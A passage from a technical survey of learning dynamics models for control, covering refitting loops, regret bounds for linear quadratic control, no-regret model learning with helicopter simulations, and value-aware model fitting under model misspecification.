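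The fitted model depends on the regularizer. Abbeel and Ng's regularizer pulls the parameters towards zero, which for this car leads to the model with reversed steering and then to a failure whose data corrects the fit. An engineer who instead pulls the parameters towards those of a simulator with weak steering could get the false model and never find out.

### Refitting without a stopping rule

Dropping the stopping rule doesn't solve this. Starting in the 1970s, control engineers studied versions of the loop that never stop, called *self-tuning regulators*. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2021) describes them as re-estimating $A$ and $B$ at each step and applying the controller that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Engineers typically add some white noise to the input.

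Without that noise, the regulator can settle on a false model, as in the car example, because once its gain converges to some $\hat K$, all new data come from that gain. Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, identify a property that these false models share, and this property suggests a remedy.

Write $J(K,\theta)$ for the average cost of gain $K$ in model $\theta$, and $J^*(\theta)$ for the lowest cost possible there. If the regulator settles on $\hat\theta$, then

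$$J^*(\hat\theta) = J(\hat K,\hat\theta) = J(\hat K,\theta_*) \ge J^*(\theta_*).$$

The first equality holds because $\hat K$ is optimal for $\hat\theta$, and the second because the two models behave identically under $\hat K$. The inequality holds because $\hat K$ may not be the best gain for the true system. So a regulator can get stuck only on a model whose optimal cost is higher than the true system's, or on one that already gives the optimal gain. The car's false model fits this pattern, with an optimal cost of 2.889.

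*Cost-biased estimation*, which is more than forty years old, therefore tilts the fit towards optimistic models:

$$\hat\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta\; \alpha(t)\,J^*(\theta) + \sum_s \lVert x_{s+1} - Ax_s - Bu_s\rVert^2.$$

The weight $\alpha(t)$ grows without limit but more slowly than $t$. A clear difference in how well two models fit the data therefore outweighs the bias, which determines the choice only when the models fit about equally well.

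Suppose the engineer knows that the car's steering strength $b$ is at most 3. Among the models that fit the teacher's data, the one with the lowest optimal cost has $b = 3$ and $a = 1.4$. It predicts that a gain of 0.427 will have a cost of 1.20 and shrink the distance to 12% of its previous value at every step. The distance actually shrinks to 57%. The data now cover two gains, so the next fit gives $a = b = 1$. Even during this test, the real cost is 1.76, well below the teacher's.

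A newer approach, also based on optimism, picks the model with the lowest optimal cost inside a confidence region around the least-squares fit. Mete and colleagues show that cost-biased estimation is a penalty version of the same problem, and they combine the two. In simulations that included a Boeing 747 and an unmanned aircraft, their combined method did much better than the confidence-region method, mainly because the confidence-region method had trouble stabilizing the system. The combined method was only marginally better than simply adding noise to the input, but the noise method, unlike theirs, started from a controller known to stabilize the system.

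### What a small model error costs

To decide how much noise is worthwhile, the engineer needs to know what a model error costs. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that for small errors the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error. They start from an exact formula. With one state and one input, it reads

$$J(K) - J_* = \Sigma_K\,(R + B^2P)\,(K-K_*)^2,$$

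where $\Sigma_K$ is the variance of the state under gain $K$, and $P$ comes from the standard recursion for the optimal controller. For the car, $R + B^2P$ is 2.618. At a gain of 0.2 the formula gives $2.778 \times 2.618 \times 0.418^2 = 1.27$, which is the difference between 2.889 and 1.618.

A small error in the model shifts the designed gain roughly in proportion, and the formula squares that shift. If the model overestimates the car's steering strength by 10%, the extra cost is about 0.0023 per step. An error of 20% costs about 0.0087, nearly four times as much. Both are well under 1% of the optimal cost.

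The result does not cover large errors. When the real steering was four times as strong as in the model, the car diverged and its average cost was infinite. Mania and colleagues note that no single error size is safe for every system. For example, if an input has almost no effect, a small error can give it no effect in the model. If the system is also unstable, no controller can then stabilize the model.

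An earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues allows for possible model error. Its extra cost shrinks more slowly than that of certainty equivalence, only in proportion to the error, but its guarantee holds for larger errors. This supports using robust design in the first rounds and certainty equivalence once the model is good.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives explicit constants for the quadratic bound. For the car, the guarantee covers errors up to about 0.0017 and limits the extra cost to 6,700 times the squared error. In the steering example, the actual extra cost at an error of 0.1 is about 0.23 times the squared error. The quadratic rate is therefore informative, but the constants are far too conservative to use as a design rule.

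### The price of added noise

For LQR, the regret is the total cost over $T$ steps minus $T$ times the optimal average cost. Suppose the engineer records $T$ steps with input noise of variance $s^2$, refits the model, and runs the new controller for another $T$ steps with the same noise.

The recorded data leave a squared error of about $1/(s^2T)$ in the parameters that a fixed gain would hide. By the quadratic rule, this error costs a constant times $1/(s^2T)$ per step, or $c_1/s^2$ over the whole run. The noise itself costs $c_2s^2$ per step. The total is

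$$\frac{c_1}{s^2} + c_2\,T s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s^2 = \sqrt{c_1/(c_2T)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{c_1c_2T}$. The noise variance should shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, and the regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

For the car near its optimal gain, $c_1$ is about 0.171 and $c_2$ is 2.618. Over a million steps, the best noise has a standard deviation of 0.016 and the regret is about 1,340, less than 0.1% of the optimal total of 1.6 million. If the noise variance is ten times larger or smaller, the regret is about 6,800. Staying at the teacher's gain would add 1.27 million to the optimal total.

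The $\sqrt T$ regret depends on the quadratic rule. If the extra cost were only proportional to the error, the first term would be $c_1\sqrt T/s$, and the best noise level would give a regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the regret after a million steps would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. An earlier analysis of the robust controller gave this $T^{2/3}$ rate.

Simchowitz and Foster turn the balance into a complete algorithm:

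1. Start with a controller $K_0$ that is known to stabilize the system, and record data until the estimates are accurate enough for a safe design.
2. Fit $A$ and $B$, and compute the controller that is optimal for them.
3. Run it for twice as long as the previous round, adding Gaussian noise whose variance shrinks like one over the square root of the round's length.
4. Return to step 2.

With $d_x$ state dimensions and $d_u$ inputs, the regret is about $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the system. The engineer needs added noise for only part of the model. For a linear system of the helicopter's size, $A$ and $B$ have 192 entries in total. Under a fixed gain, the natural disturbances are enough to estimate 144 combinations of these entries, which make up the closed-loop matrix, and the other 48 require added noise.

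No method can improve much on $\sqrt T$ regret in general. Simchowitz and Foster compare the system $(A, B)$ with alternatives of the form $(A - \Delta K_*,\, B + \Delta)$, which behave identically to it under its optimal controller $K_*$. The optimal controllers for these alternatives differ from $K_*$ by an amount proportional to $\Delta$. A learner that stays close to $K_*$ can't tell which system it has, so in one of them its regret is about $\Delta^2$ per step, or $T\Delta^2$ in total. To tell them apart, it must deviate from $K_*$, which adds about $1/\Delta^2$ to its total regret. If $\Delta^2 = 1/\sqrt T$, the regret is about $\sqrt T$ in either case.

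This settled the open question of whether logarithmic regret is possible. Some researchers had expected it to be, because the cost is strongly curved around its minimum, which gives logarithmic regret in many simpler problems. The result also means that plain random noise is about as good as any cleverer exploration in LQR. In finite MDPs, however, random deviations can take time exponential in the horizon to find a good policy.

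Abbeel and Ng's loop could help meet the algorithm's first requirement, a stabilizing controller. A competent teacher already supplies one, but the loop's final policy may be better. An engineer could run the loop until its policy performs as well as the teacher, then continue with longer rounds and weak input noise. Starting without a teacher is harder. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that existing methods of this kind need either a stabilizing policy or extremely small initial errors. It avoids both requirements by using direct adaptive control, which adjusts the controller itself instead of a model.

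### When the loop needs no lasting noise

Regret can grow much more slowly if the engineer already knows part of the model. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) proves that expected regret of order $\log^2 T$ is possible in two cases.

If $B$ is known, the closed-loop data under any gain determine $A$, because the disturbances provide all the excitation needed. If $A$ is known, the data determine $B$ as long as the optimal controller uses every input direction enough. When the optimal gain is close to zero, the controller applies very little input, so its data contain little information about $B$. Cassel and colleagues show that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is then unavoidable, even with one state and one input.

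Jedra and Proutiere improve the rate in both cases to $\log T$. Earlier algorithms held each controller fixed for rounds of growing length, mostly to keep the analysis manageable. Theirs can refit at every step, or as rarely as each time the amount of data doubles, with the same dependence on $T$, so how often to refit is mainly a matter of convenience in LQR.

Minimum variance control, which puts no penalty on the input, offers another way to reach a logarithmic rate besides prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues recount that Lai and Wei obtained asymptotically logarithmic regret in the 1980s with occasional probing inputs, while Lin, Kumar and Seidman argued that self-tuning can fail for other costs. *Finite Time Regret Bounds for Minimum Variance Control of Autoregressive Systems* (2023) bounds the regret over finite running times, with order $\log T$ when the noise is bounded and a small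 power of $\log T$ when it isn't.

The condition that hidden parameters don't affect the optimal gain, called controller identifiability, explains all these cases. Liu assumes that the engineer starts with a model whose error is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 for a million steps. The best achievable regret then falls into one of three classes:

- It stays bounded if small changes in the model don't affect the optimal gain to first order.
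- It grows like $\log T$ if they do, but only through parameters that the data reveal.
- It grows like $\sqrt T$ if a hidden parameter affects the gain.

In the last class, an engineer who never refits also has regret of order $\sqrt T$, because a squared model error of $1/\sqrt T$ adds about $\sqrt T$ to the regret over $T$ steps. For most LQR problems with a penalty on the input, there is little reason to keep refitting a model this accurate.

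Vignola and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a good initial model. It starts with a short warm-up and, when the condition holds, has expected regret of order $\log^2 T$. The engineer usually can't check the condition in advance, because it depends on the unknown system, but certain prior knowledge guarantees it. In their example, a cart balances a pole and the cost doesn't penalize force. The engineer only has to know the ratio in which a push affects the cart and the pole, which is fixed by the pole's length. In simulations of 700,000 steps, regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound when the learner knew this ratio, and grew visibly faster when the learner had to estimate it.

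The constant in their bound can become very large when a system nearly violates the condition. They prove that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable over a family of such systems, even with no penalty on the input. But this lower bound is positive only after about 44 million steps, so the difference between the two rates can take a long time to appear in practice.

*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) extends the faster, logarithmic regret rate to nonlinear systems over repeated episodes. According to Vignola and colleagues, the result requires the optimal policy itself to excite the system persistently.

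### The guarantees compared

| Work | Benchmark | Initial requirement | Added excitation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, linear case | The teacher | Demonstrations; bounded features, inputs and rewards | None | Within $\alpha$ of the teacher after polynomially many rounds |
| Simchowitz and Foster | Optimal controller | A stabilizing controller | Noise with shrinking variance | Regret about $\sqrt T$, the best possible in general |
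| Mete and colleagues | Optimal controller | A bounded set of models, each strongly stabilized by its own optimal gain | None; optimistic estimates | Regret about $\sqrt T$ |
| Jedra and Proutiere, $B$ known | Optimal controller | A stabilizing controller and $B$ | None | Expected regret about $\log T$ |
| Vignola and colleagues | Optimal controller | A stabilizing controller, rough bounds on the system, and controller identifiability | Noise in a short warm-up | Expected regret about $\log^2 T$ |
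| Liu | Optimal controller | A model with error of order $T^{-1/4}$ | None | Bounded, $\log T$ or $\sqrt T$, depending on the system |

All the results in the table assume that the true system lies in the model class. The LQR results also assume that the engineer measures the full state.

### What regret leaves out

An engineer can't measure these rates from a single run because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, noise makes even the optimal controller's total cost vary with a standard deviation of order $\sqrt T$. For the car, a million steps under the optimal controller cost 1.618 million, plus or minus about 2,650. The regret of 1,340 from the earlier calculation is only about half that variation. To see whether refitting still helps, it is better to compare the gains or the fitted parameters between rounds, or to simulate both controllers with the same noise.

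Averages also hide rare failures. Before Cassel and colleagues' work, the bounds generally held only with high probability, which left a small chance that a bad estimate would destabilize the system and produce an enormous cost. They introduced a rule, which Vignola and colleagues also use, that switches permanently back to the initial stabilizing controller at signs of trouble. Jedra and Proutiere's version switches back only until the state has settled, and they prove that the expected number of steps spent on the initial controller is finite, however long the run.

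Even then, low regret does not guarantee safety. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) notes that regret adds up excess cost and so doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. A regret of 1,340 could mean a car that is slightly off its path for a million steps, or one that follows it perfectly except for a single excursion 30 units away. Only the first kind of error would be acceptable for a helicopter.

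## What can be promised when no model in the class is exact

Abbeel and Ng's proofs require a model that stays accurate for the teacher's policy as data from other policies are added. An exact model fits data from every policy, so new data don't worsen its fit. If the class contains no exact model, fitting data from new policies can make the model less accurate on the teacher's demonstrations.

Suppose a machine can take two routes, and the teacher always takes the good one. The class contains three models. A model's error on a route is 0 if its predictions there are exact and 1 if they are completely wrong.

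| Model | Error on the teacher's route | Error on the other route | Route its best policy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | The other |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | The teacher's |
| C | 1 | 0 | The other |

The engineer records one demonstration, and A fits it best. A wrongly predicts that the other route is even better, so the first controller takes that route and fails. After 99 such trials, the engineer pools all the data. The average errors are now 0.99 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C, so the fit selects C. C correctly predicts that the other route is bad, but wrongly predicts that the teacher's route is worse. The next controller therefore takes the other route again and fails. Adding its data lowers C's average error further, so later fits keep selecting C and the controller keeps failing.

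In the proof for linear systems, the demonstrations give the true parameters a lead that later data almost never erase. Here B starts with a lead of 0.98 over C, but each trial on the other route reduces it by 0.02, so 49 such trials erase it.

The engineer can prevent this by giving the one demonstration as much total weight as the 99 trials. The average errors are then about 0.5 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.5 for C. The fit selects B, and the next controller takes the teacher's route. This equal weighting is the main change Ross and Bagnell make to Abbeel and Ng's loop.

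### The algorithm

Ross and Bagnell assume an exploration distribution $\nu$, a fixed source of states and actions that the engineer can sample in every round. It can be an expert's demonstrations, points near a desired trajectory, or an existing controller with some noise added to its actions. The loop starts from an initial guess of the model and a policy computed from it, and then repeats three steps:

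1. The engineer collects a fixed number of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Each transition comes from $\nu$ with probability one half, and otherwise from a run of the current policy.
2. A no-regret learner updates the model.
3. The engineer computes a policy that is best, or nearly best, for the new model.

The engineer runs the policy, stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keeps only the last transition. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a cost count for less the later it occurs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run lasts ten steps on average. The states sampled this way follow the discounted state distribution, which weights each state as the total discounted cost does.

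A *no-regret* learner chooses a model before each round and then incurs a loss on that round's data. Over many rounds, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, however the data change. Refitting to all the data with a regularizer has this property for many common losses, including those for linear models. Refitting to only the latest trial lacks it, because in the left-right example a learner that does this could make an error in every round, while a single model that predicts 0 for both routes would make none.

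### The two bounds

Ross and Bagnell compare this loop with a *batch* method, in which the engineer collects all the data from $\nu$, fits one model and designs one controller. The bounds use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $J(\pi)$ | Expected total discounted cost of policy $\pi$ on the real system | 0 to 10 |
| $\pi'$ | Any policy chosen for comparison, such as the teacher's | |
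| $\epsilon_{oc}$ | How much better $\pi'$ is than the computed policy inside the model | 0 |
| $\epsilon$ | Average $L_1$ distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state | 0.01 |
| $c^{\pi}$ | Mismatch factor: the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\nu$ visit the same state and action | 2 for $\pi'$, 50 for the learned policy |
| $C_{rng}$ | Difference between the highest and lowest cost per step | 1 |
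| $H$ | $\gamma C_{rng}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which converts model error into cost | 90 |

The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the variational distance in the Simulation Lemma. A mismatch factor of 50 could mean that the learned policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up only 1% of the exploration data. If half of the exploration data come from the teacher, the teacher's mismatch factor is at most 2.

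For the batch method, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{oc} + \frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon.$$

For the loop, let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy from all the rounds and $\bar\pi$ the policy that picks one of them at random before each trial. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\bar\pi) \le J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{oc} + c^{\pi'} H\,(\bar\epsilon_{mdl} + \bar\epsilon_{rgt}).$$

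The bar on $\bar\epsilon_{oc}$ marks an average over the rounds. The modelling error $\bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ is the error of the best model in the class on the combined data from all rounds. The regret $\bar\epsilon_{rgt}$ is the learner's average extra loss compared with that model, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

With the values in the table, a modelling error of 0.01, and no remaining regret, the loop's excess cost is at most $2 \times 90 \times 0.01 = 1.8$. The batch bound is $26 \times 90 \times 0.01 = 23.4$, which is uninformative because the total cost can't exceed 10.

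The loop's bound has no mismatch factor for the learned policy. In the batch method, the engineer can't know this factor in advance, and it may be large because planning tends to favor regions where scarce data make costs look too low. Uniform exploration is often the best protection, but the factors can then grow with the number of states and actions. Ross and Bagnell also show that the batch bound is tight: some systems reach it exactly.

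Using 0.01 for both methods somewhat favors the loop. The batch method needs a model that is accurate only on the exploration data, while the loop needs one that is also accurate on the data from all its own policies. An inexact class may contain a model that meets the batch method's requirement but none that meets the loop's.

The guarantee therefore implies that either the loop finds a policy about as good as any that the exploration data cover well, or no model in the class fits the combined data. In the second case, engineers can tell from the training error that they need a better class. The batch method, by contrast, can fail even when its training error is low.

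### Why the bound holds

Vemula and colleagues write out the main step, which applies the Simulation Lemma twice. The difference in real cost between the learned policy and $\pi'$ is the sum of three terms: the difference in their cost under the model, the model's error in the cost of the learned policy, and the model's error in the cost of $\pi'$.

The planner keeps the difference inside the model below $\epsilon_{oc}$. Each of the other parts is at most $H/2$ times the model's average error on the states and actions that the policy in question visits. An error of $\epsilon$ in the probabilities changes the expected future cost by at most $\epsilon/2$ times the range of future costs, which is $C_{rng}/(1-\gamma)$. Summing over a discounted trial multiplies this bound by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the factor $H/2$.

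In the batch method, the engineer controls only the model's error on $\nu$. Since a policy $\pi$ visits any state-action pair at most $c^\pi$ times as often as $\nu$ does, the model's average error under $\pi$ is at most $c^\pi\epsilon$. Adding the terms for the two policies gives the batch bound.

In the loop, half of each round's data come from the learned policy itself. If the model's average error is $e_\pi$ on those data and $e_\nu$ on the exploration data, the two parts add up to at most

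$$\frac{H}{2}\,(e_\pi + c^{\pi'}e_\nu) \;\le\; c^{\pi'}H\,\frac{e_\pi+e_\nu}{2},$$

because $c^{\pi'}$ is never below 1. The last fraction is the model's average error on that round's data.

The engineer chose this model before collecting those data, so a good fit to past rounds doesn't guarantee a small error. A no-regret learner limits this error on average, which gives the terms $\bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ and $\bar\epsilon_{rgt}$.

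The result bounds an average over rounds, so it doesn't cover every policy. If half the policies have a cost of 2 and half have a cost of 8, then $\bar\pi$, which picks one at random, has an expected cost of 5. The engineer can do better by testing the policies and keeping the best. Ross and Bagnell report that the last policy often performs equally well, but they guarantee this only if the policies' state distributions settle near a fixed distribution. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a cost range of 1, if the distributions end up within an $L_1$ distance of 0.05 of some fixed distribution, the last policy's cost eventually exceeds that of $\bar\pi$ by at most 0.5.

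The loop also needs a good planner. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that the loop may perform poorly with a suboptimal planner, and notes that near-optimal planners are rare for complex problems. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting each planning step from the previous policy, since the model often changes only slightly between rounds.

### How much data, and how small an error

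For a finite MDP with a table as its model, the class is exact and $\bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ is zero. The number of transitions needed then grows like $|S|^2|A|/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the target accuracy and the excess cost is of order $c^{\pi'}\epsilon$. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=1$, this is 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. R-MAX needs 200 million by the same calculation, but it has to find the good states without an exploration distribution. With a simpler class, the number of transitions can depend only on the complexity of the class, not on the number of states.

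Keeping the model error to 0.01 is a strict requirement for a machine with little noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the predicted mean can typically be wrong by only about 1% of the noise's standard deviation. On a machine with no noise, a deterministic model whose predicted next position is off by one millimetre has an $L_1$ error of 2, the largest possible. The bound is then useless, even if the model is excellent for control.

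Engineers also can't compute the $L_1$ distance, because each transition shows only one of the possible next states. They can instead minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, by maximizing the likelihood of the data. For linear models this amounts to linear regression. But a small KL divergence guarantees only that the $L_1$ distance is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore allows an $L_1$ distance of up to 0.14, which raises the loop's bound in the example to 25. The formula is more useful for choosing where to collect data than for predicting costs.

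### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state dimensions and 4 controls. They ran every method 20 times, using the same 20 random seeds.

| Task | Model | Transitions per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | Linear | 100 | 50 |
| Hover, controls delayed by one step | Linear | 100 | 100 |
| Nose-in funnel, four circuits | Linear, different at each time step | 500 | 100 |

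No model in these classes is exact. With the delay, for example, the next state depends on something that the recorded state leaves out.

Ross and Bagnell tried three exploration distributions: noisy points along the desired trajectory, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same controller with noise added to its controls. They computed the expert controller from a linear approximation of the true dynamics.

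The loop outperformed the batch method on all three tasks with all three distributions. On each hover task, the batch method performed well with only one distribution, while the loop eventually performed well with all three. The loop even outperformed the expert on the hover tasks, where the expert's linear approximation was less accurate in the states that noise and delay led to.

The real helicopter flights left open whether flying the current controller helps more than collecting the same amount of extra data from the expert. These tests gave every method the same number of transitions, and in the simulator, at least, flying the current controller helped more.

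Abbeel and Ng's method improved the first policy but then plateaued on the hover tasks, and it improved the funnel only slightly. It used the expert only in the first round, so the expert's data made up 2% of the total after 50 rounds and 1% after 100. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to this lack of further demonstrations.

A human pilot can't fly in every round as easily as a simulated expert can. An engineer could instead store the pilot's demonstrations and increase their weight until they count for half the fit. This keeps the balance between demonstrations and data from the current controller, but it doesn't reduce the noise in a small set of recordings. Sampling noisy points along a trajectory is harder still on a real helicopter, because somebody would have to put the helicopter in each sampled state.

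### A loop that settles on a poor controller

In process control, Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995) showed in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes* that alternating between identification and control design need not reach even a local minimum of the design cost when the model is too simple. This happens because each refit treats the recorded data as fixed, although they depend on the model.

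The car with delayed steering shows how this can happen. The real car follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_{t-1} + w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ has variance 1. The engineer's model is $x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t + w_t$, which leaves out the delay, and the cost is $x^2+u^2$. Under the policy $u=-kx$, least squares with unlimited data gives $b = 1/(1+k)$. Starting from a gentle controller and refitting to the latest data gives:

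| Controller | Gain $k$ | Steering strength $b$ fitted to its data | Real cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.15 |
| After one refit | 0.68 | 0.60 | 4.18 |
| After two refits | 0.75 | 0.57 | 5.21 |
| Where the loop settles | 0.755 | 0.57 | 5.40 |
| Best fixed gain | 0.385 | 0.72 | 2.82 |

Every refit makes the controller worse, and the loop settles at nearly twice the lowest cost a fixed gain can achieve. The class contains a model that leads to the best gain, with $b=2.21$, but its steering is more than twice as strong as the real car's, so refitting would never produce it.

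The final model even predicts the cost of 5.40 correctly if the engineer estimates the noise variance from the residuals. But the residuals are correlated with the previous steering action, which is evidence of the delay missing from the model.

Drawing half the data from the initial controller hardly helps. The gain then settles at about 0.75, because the data from that controller's gentle steering have little influence on the regression. This doesn't contradict the idea behind Ross and Bagnell's bound, since no model in the class predicts the delayed car well. At the final gain, the typical error in the predicted mean is larger than the noise. The better remedy is to add the previous action to the state, which makes the class exact and allows a cost of 2.62.

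The 1995 paper also identifies an exception when the real output can match the desired output perfectly and there is no noise. The iterative schemes are then essentially equivalent to minimizing the real cost directly. Hjalmarsson and colleagues had already proposed such a direct method in *A convergent iterative restricted complexity control design scheme*. The method, which became known as iterative feedback tuning, adjusts the controller's parameters without fitting a model.

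In each round of the method, as Gevers describes it, the engineer runs the plant three times with the current controller. Two runs are normal operation, and in the other the reference signal is the usual reference minus the output from the first run. The three runs give an unbiased estimate of how the real cost changes with each controller parameter, and the engineer moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. Under reasonable conditions, and provided that every controller along the way is stable, the method converges to a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the cost further. On the delayed car, it would lower the gain from 0.755 towards 0.385.

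The chemical company Solvay used the method on controllers already running in real plants. The variance of the controlled quantity fell by 25% to 87%, depending on the control loop, typically after two to six rounds. But the controllers had only a few parameters to tune, and the method doesn't produce a model that the engineer could use for a different task.

### Fitting the model for its effect on decisions

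Another response is to keep the model but change the fitting objective. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) traces the term *objective mismatch* to work that found only a weak link between a model's accuracy and how well its controller performed. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) studies the same mismatch in newer models that predict a learned summary of the next observation.

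Vemula and colleagues give an example with two candidate models. A single choice, made at state A, determines whether the machine ends up in a high-cost state. The first model is correct at A and wrong everywhere else, but there it only mistakes one state for another with the same cost. The second is wrong only at A. Ordinary fitting selects the second model because it makes fewer errors, although only the first leads to a good policy.

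*Value-aware* fitting compares the future costs of the predicted and observed next states, instead of the states themselves. In Vemula and colleagues' version, the loss is

$$\ell(M) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s''\sim M(s,a)}\,V(s'')\,\right|,$$

where $s'$ is the recorded next state, $s''$ is the model's prediction, and $V$ is the expected future cost of the current policy in the current model. Confusing two states with the same future cost adds nothing to the loss.

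They combine this loss with Ross and Bagnell's even data mix, and replace full planning with a cheaper step that improves the policy only at states from the exploration distribution. The resulting bound uses the error in predicted future cost instead of the error in predicted probabilities, so it no longer needs the large factor that converted probability error into cost error. However, the mismatch factor of $\pi'$ now also multiplies the planning error, so the method depends more on good exploration data.

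In a small simulated version of the two-model example, ordinary fitting settled on the bad model, while value-aware fitting chose the good one more often. In another test, the real dynamics were linear and changed over time, but the models' dynamics were fixed. The cost depended only on the final state and the control effort. The value-aware method quickly found a simple model whose controller brought the final state to zero, while Ross and Bagnell's method converged slowly because it fitted the model to the dynamics at every step.

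Vemula and colleagues' method also outperformed Ross and Bagnell's on the simulated helicopter with the same amount of data. In that experiment they used ordinary model fitting, so the result supports their planning step, which needs less computation, and not the value-aware loss. They acknowledge that the loss is hard to use on large problems, where the future cost in the model is only an estimate.

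One of several other versions weights each prediction error by how quickly the future cost changes with that part of the state. If the cost changes by 10 per metre of height and 0.1 per metre of sideways position, a squared height error counts 10,000 times as much as an equal sideways one. Another version minimizes the worst error over a set of possible cost functions. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to minimizing the Wasserstein distance if these functions can't change faster than some fixed rate. That distance measures how far the predicted probability has to move to match the true distribution, so a prediction that is one millimetre off has an error of one millimetre.

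Value-aware losses can also select the wrong model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the usual versions, which compare one random prediction with one recorded outcome, favour models with too little randomness. Suppose the next state has a future cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct model has an average squared loss of 50, because its random predictions often differ from the random outcomes. A model that always predicts a state with a cost of 6 has a loss of only 26, although the true average is 5. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, which reduces the correct model's loss to 25 and leaves the other model's at 26.

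Value-aware fitting does not make up for a missing state variable either. For the delayed car with Gaussian noise, choosing $b$ to minimize the squared error in predicted future cost makes the loop settle at a gain of about 0.82. The real cost is then 7.4 per step, worse than the 5.40 from ordinary fitting.

### When ordinary fitting is enough

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, work out which inexact models still lead to the optimal policy. A sufficient condition is

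$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[V^*(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[V^*(s')\big] = \Delta \quad\text{for every state and action},$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal future reward on the real system and $\Delta$ is a constant. The model may misjudge the future by any amount, as long as it does so equally for all actions in all states. A deterministic model can meet this condition even if the real system is random.

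Their battery example shows how a model that is right on average can fail. The battery stores between 0 and 1 units of energy, and its owner buys energy at a price of 2 and sells it at a price of 1. Local consumption randomly changes the stored amount by up to 0.05 per step. A model that correctly predicts only the average next state leaves out this variation, and its best policy differs significantly from the true optimum. This is probably because selling until the battery is empty looks safe in the model, but on the real system a random drop would then incur a heavy penalty.

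For LQR, a model that predicts the average next state correctly is enough. The same is approximately true of smooth tracking problems in which the system stays close to its target. This helps explain why ordinary fitting worked well for the helicopter's trajectories. The result doesn't apply to the delayed car because its model mispredicts even the average next state.

Value-aware losses also need an estimate of future cost or reward. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (2026) points out that engineers often lack one when they adapt a pretrained model to reach new goals. It instead proposes optimism, building on the same idea as cost-biased estimation. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* addresses only prediction but scores the model on many-step simulations, and leaves tests in closed-loop control to future work.

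### Regret when the model stays wrong

For LQR, a lasting model error adds regret at every step. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) studies a learner that knows the general form of the dynamics only approximately, for instance from data on related systems. Its regret bound includes a term that grows linearly with the number of steps, and this term grows more slowly when the error in the assumed form is smaller.

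Such a learner can still do better at first than one that starts with no knowledge of the form. Suppose the wrong form adds 0.001 to the regret at each step. Over 10,000 steps it adds 10, while the car's best noise schedule for learning both parameters has a regret of about 134. Over a million steps the figures are 1,000 and 1,340, and after about 1.8 million steps the wrong form has the higher regret. An engineer can reasonably accept a slightly wrong model for a short run, but should eventually enlarge the class during a long one.

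*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends bounds that include an explicit term for model error to learners penalized for departing from a reference policy.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead drops the assumption of a correct model and studies when a learner can perform nearly as well as the best policy in a given class. Taking the best policy for each model turns any class of models into a class of policies of the same size. For the delayed car, the models with different values of $b$ become a set of gains, and the benchmark is the gain of 0.385 that the refitting loop did not find.

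## Running the loop with neural-network models and simulators

Many robot-learning methods now use a large neural network as the model, or a physics simulator corrected with recorded data. The steps of the refitting loop stay the same. A policy trained in simulation or on demonstrations usually replaces the teacher in the first round, and the design step trains that policy further inside the model.

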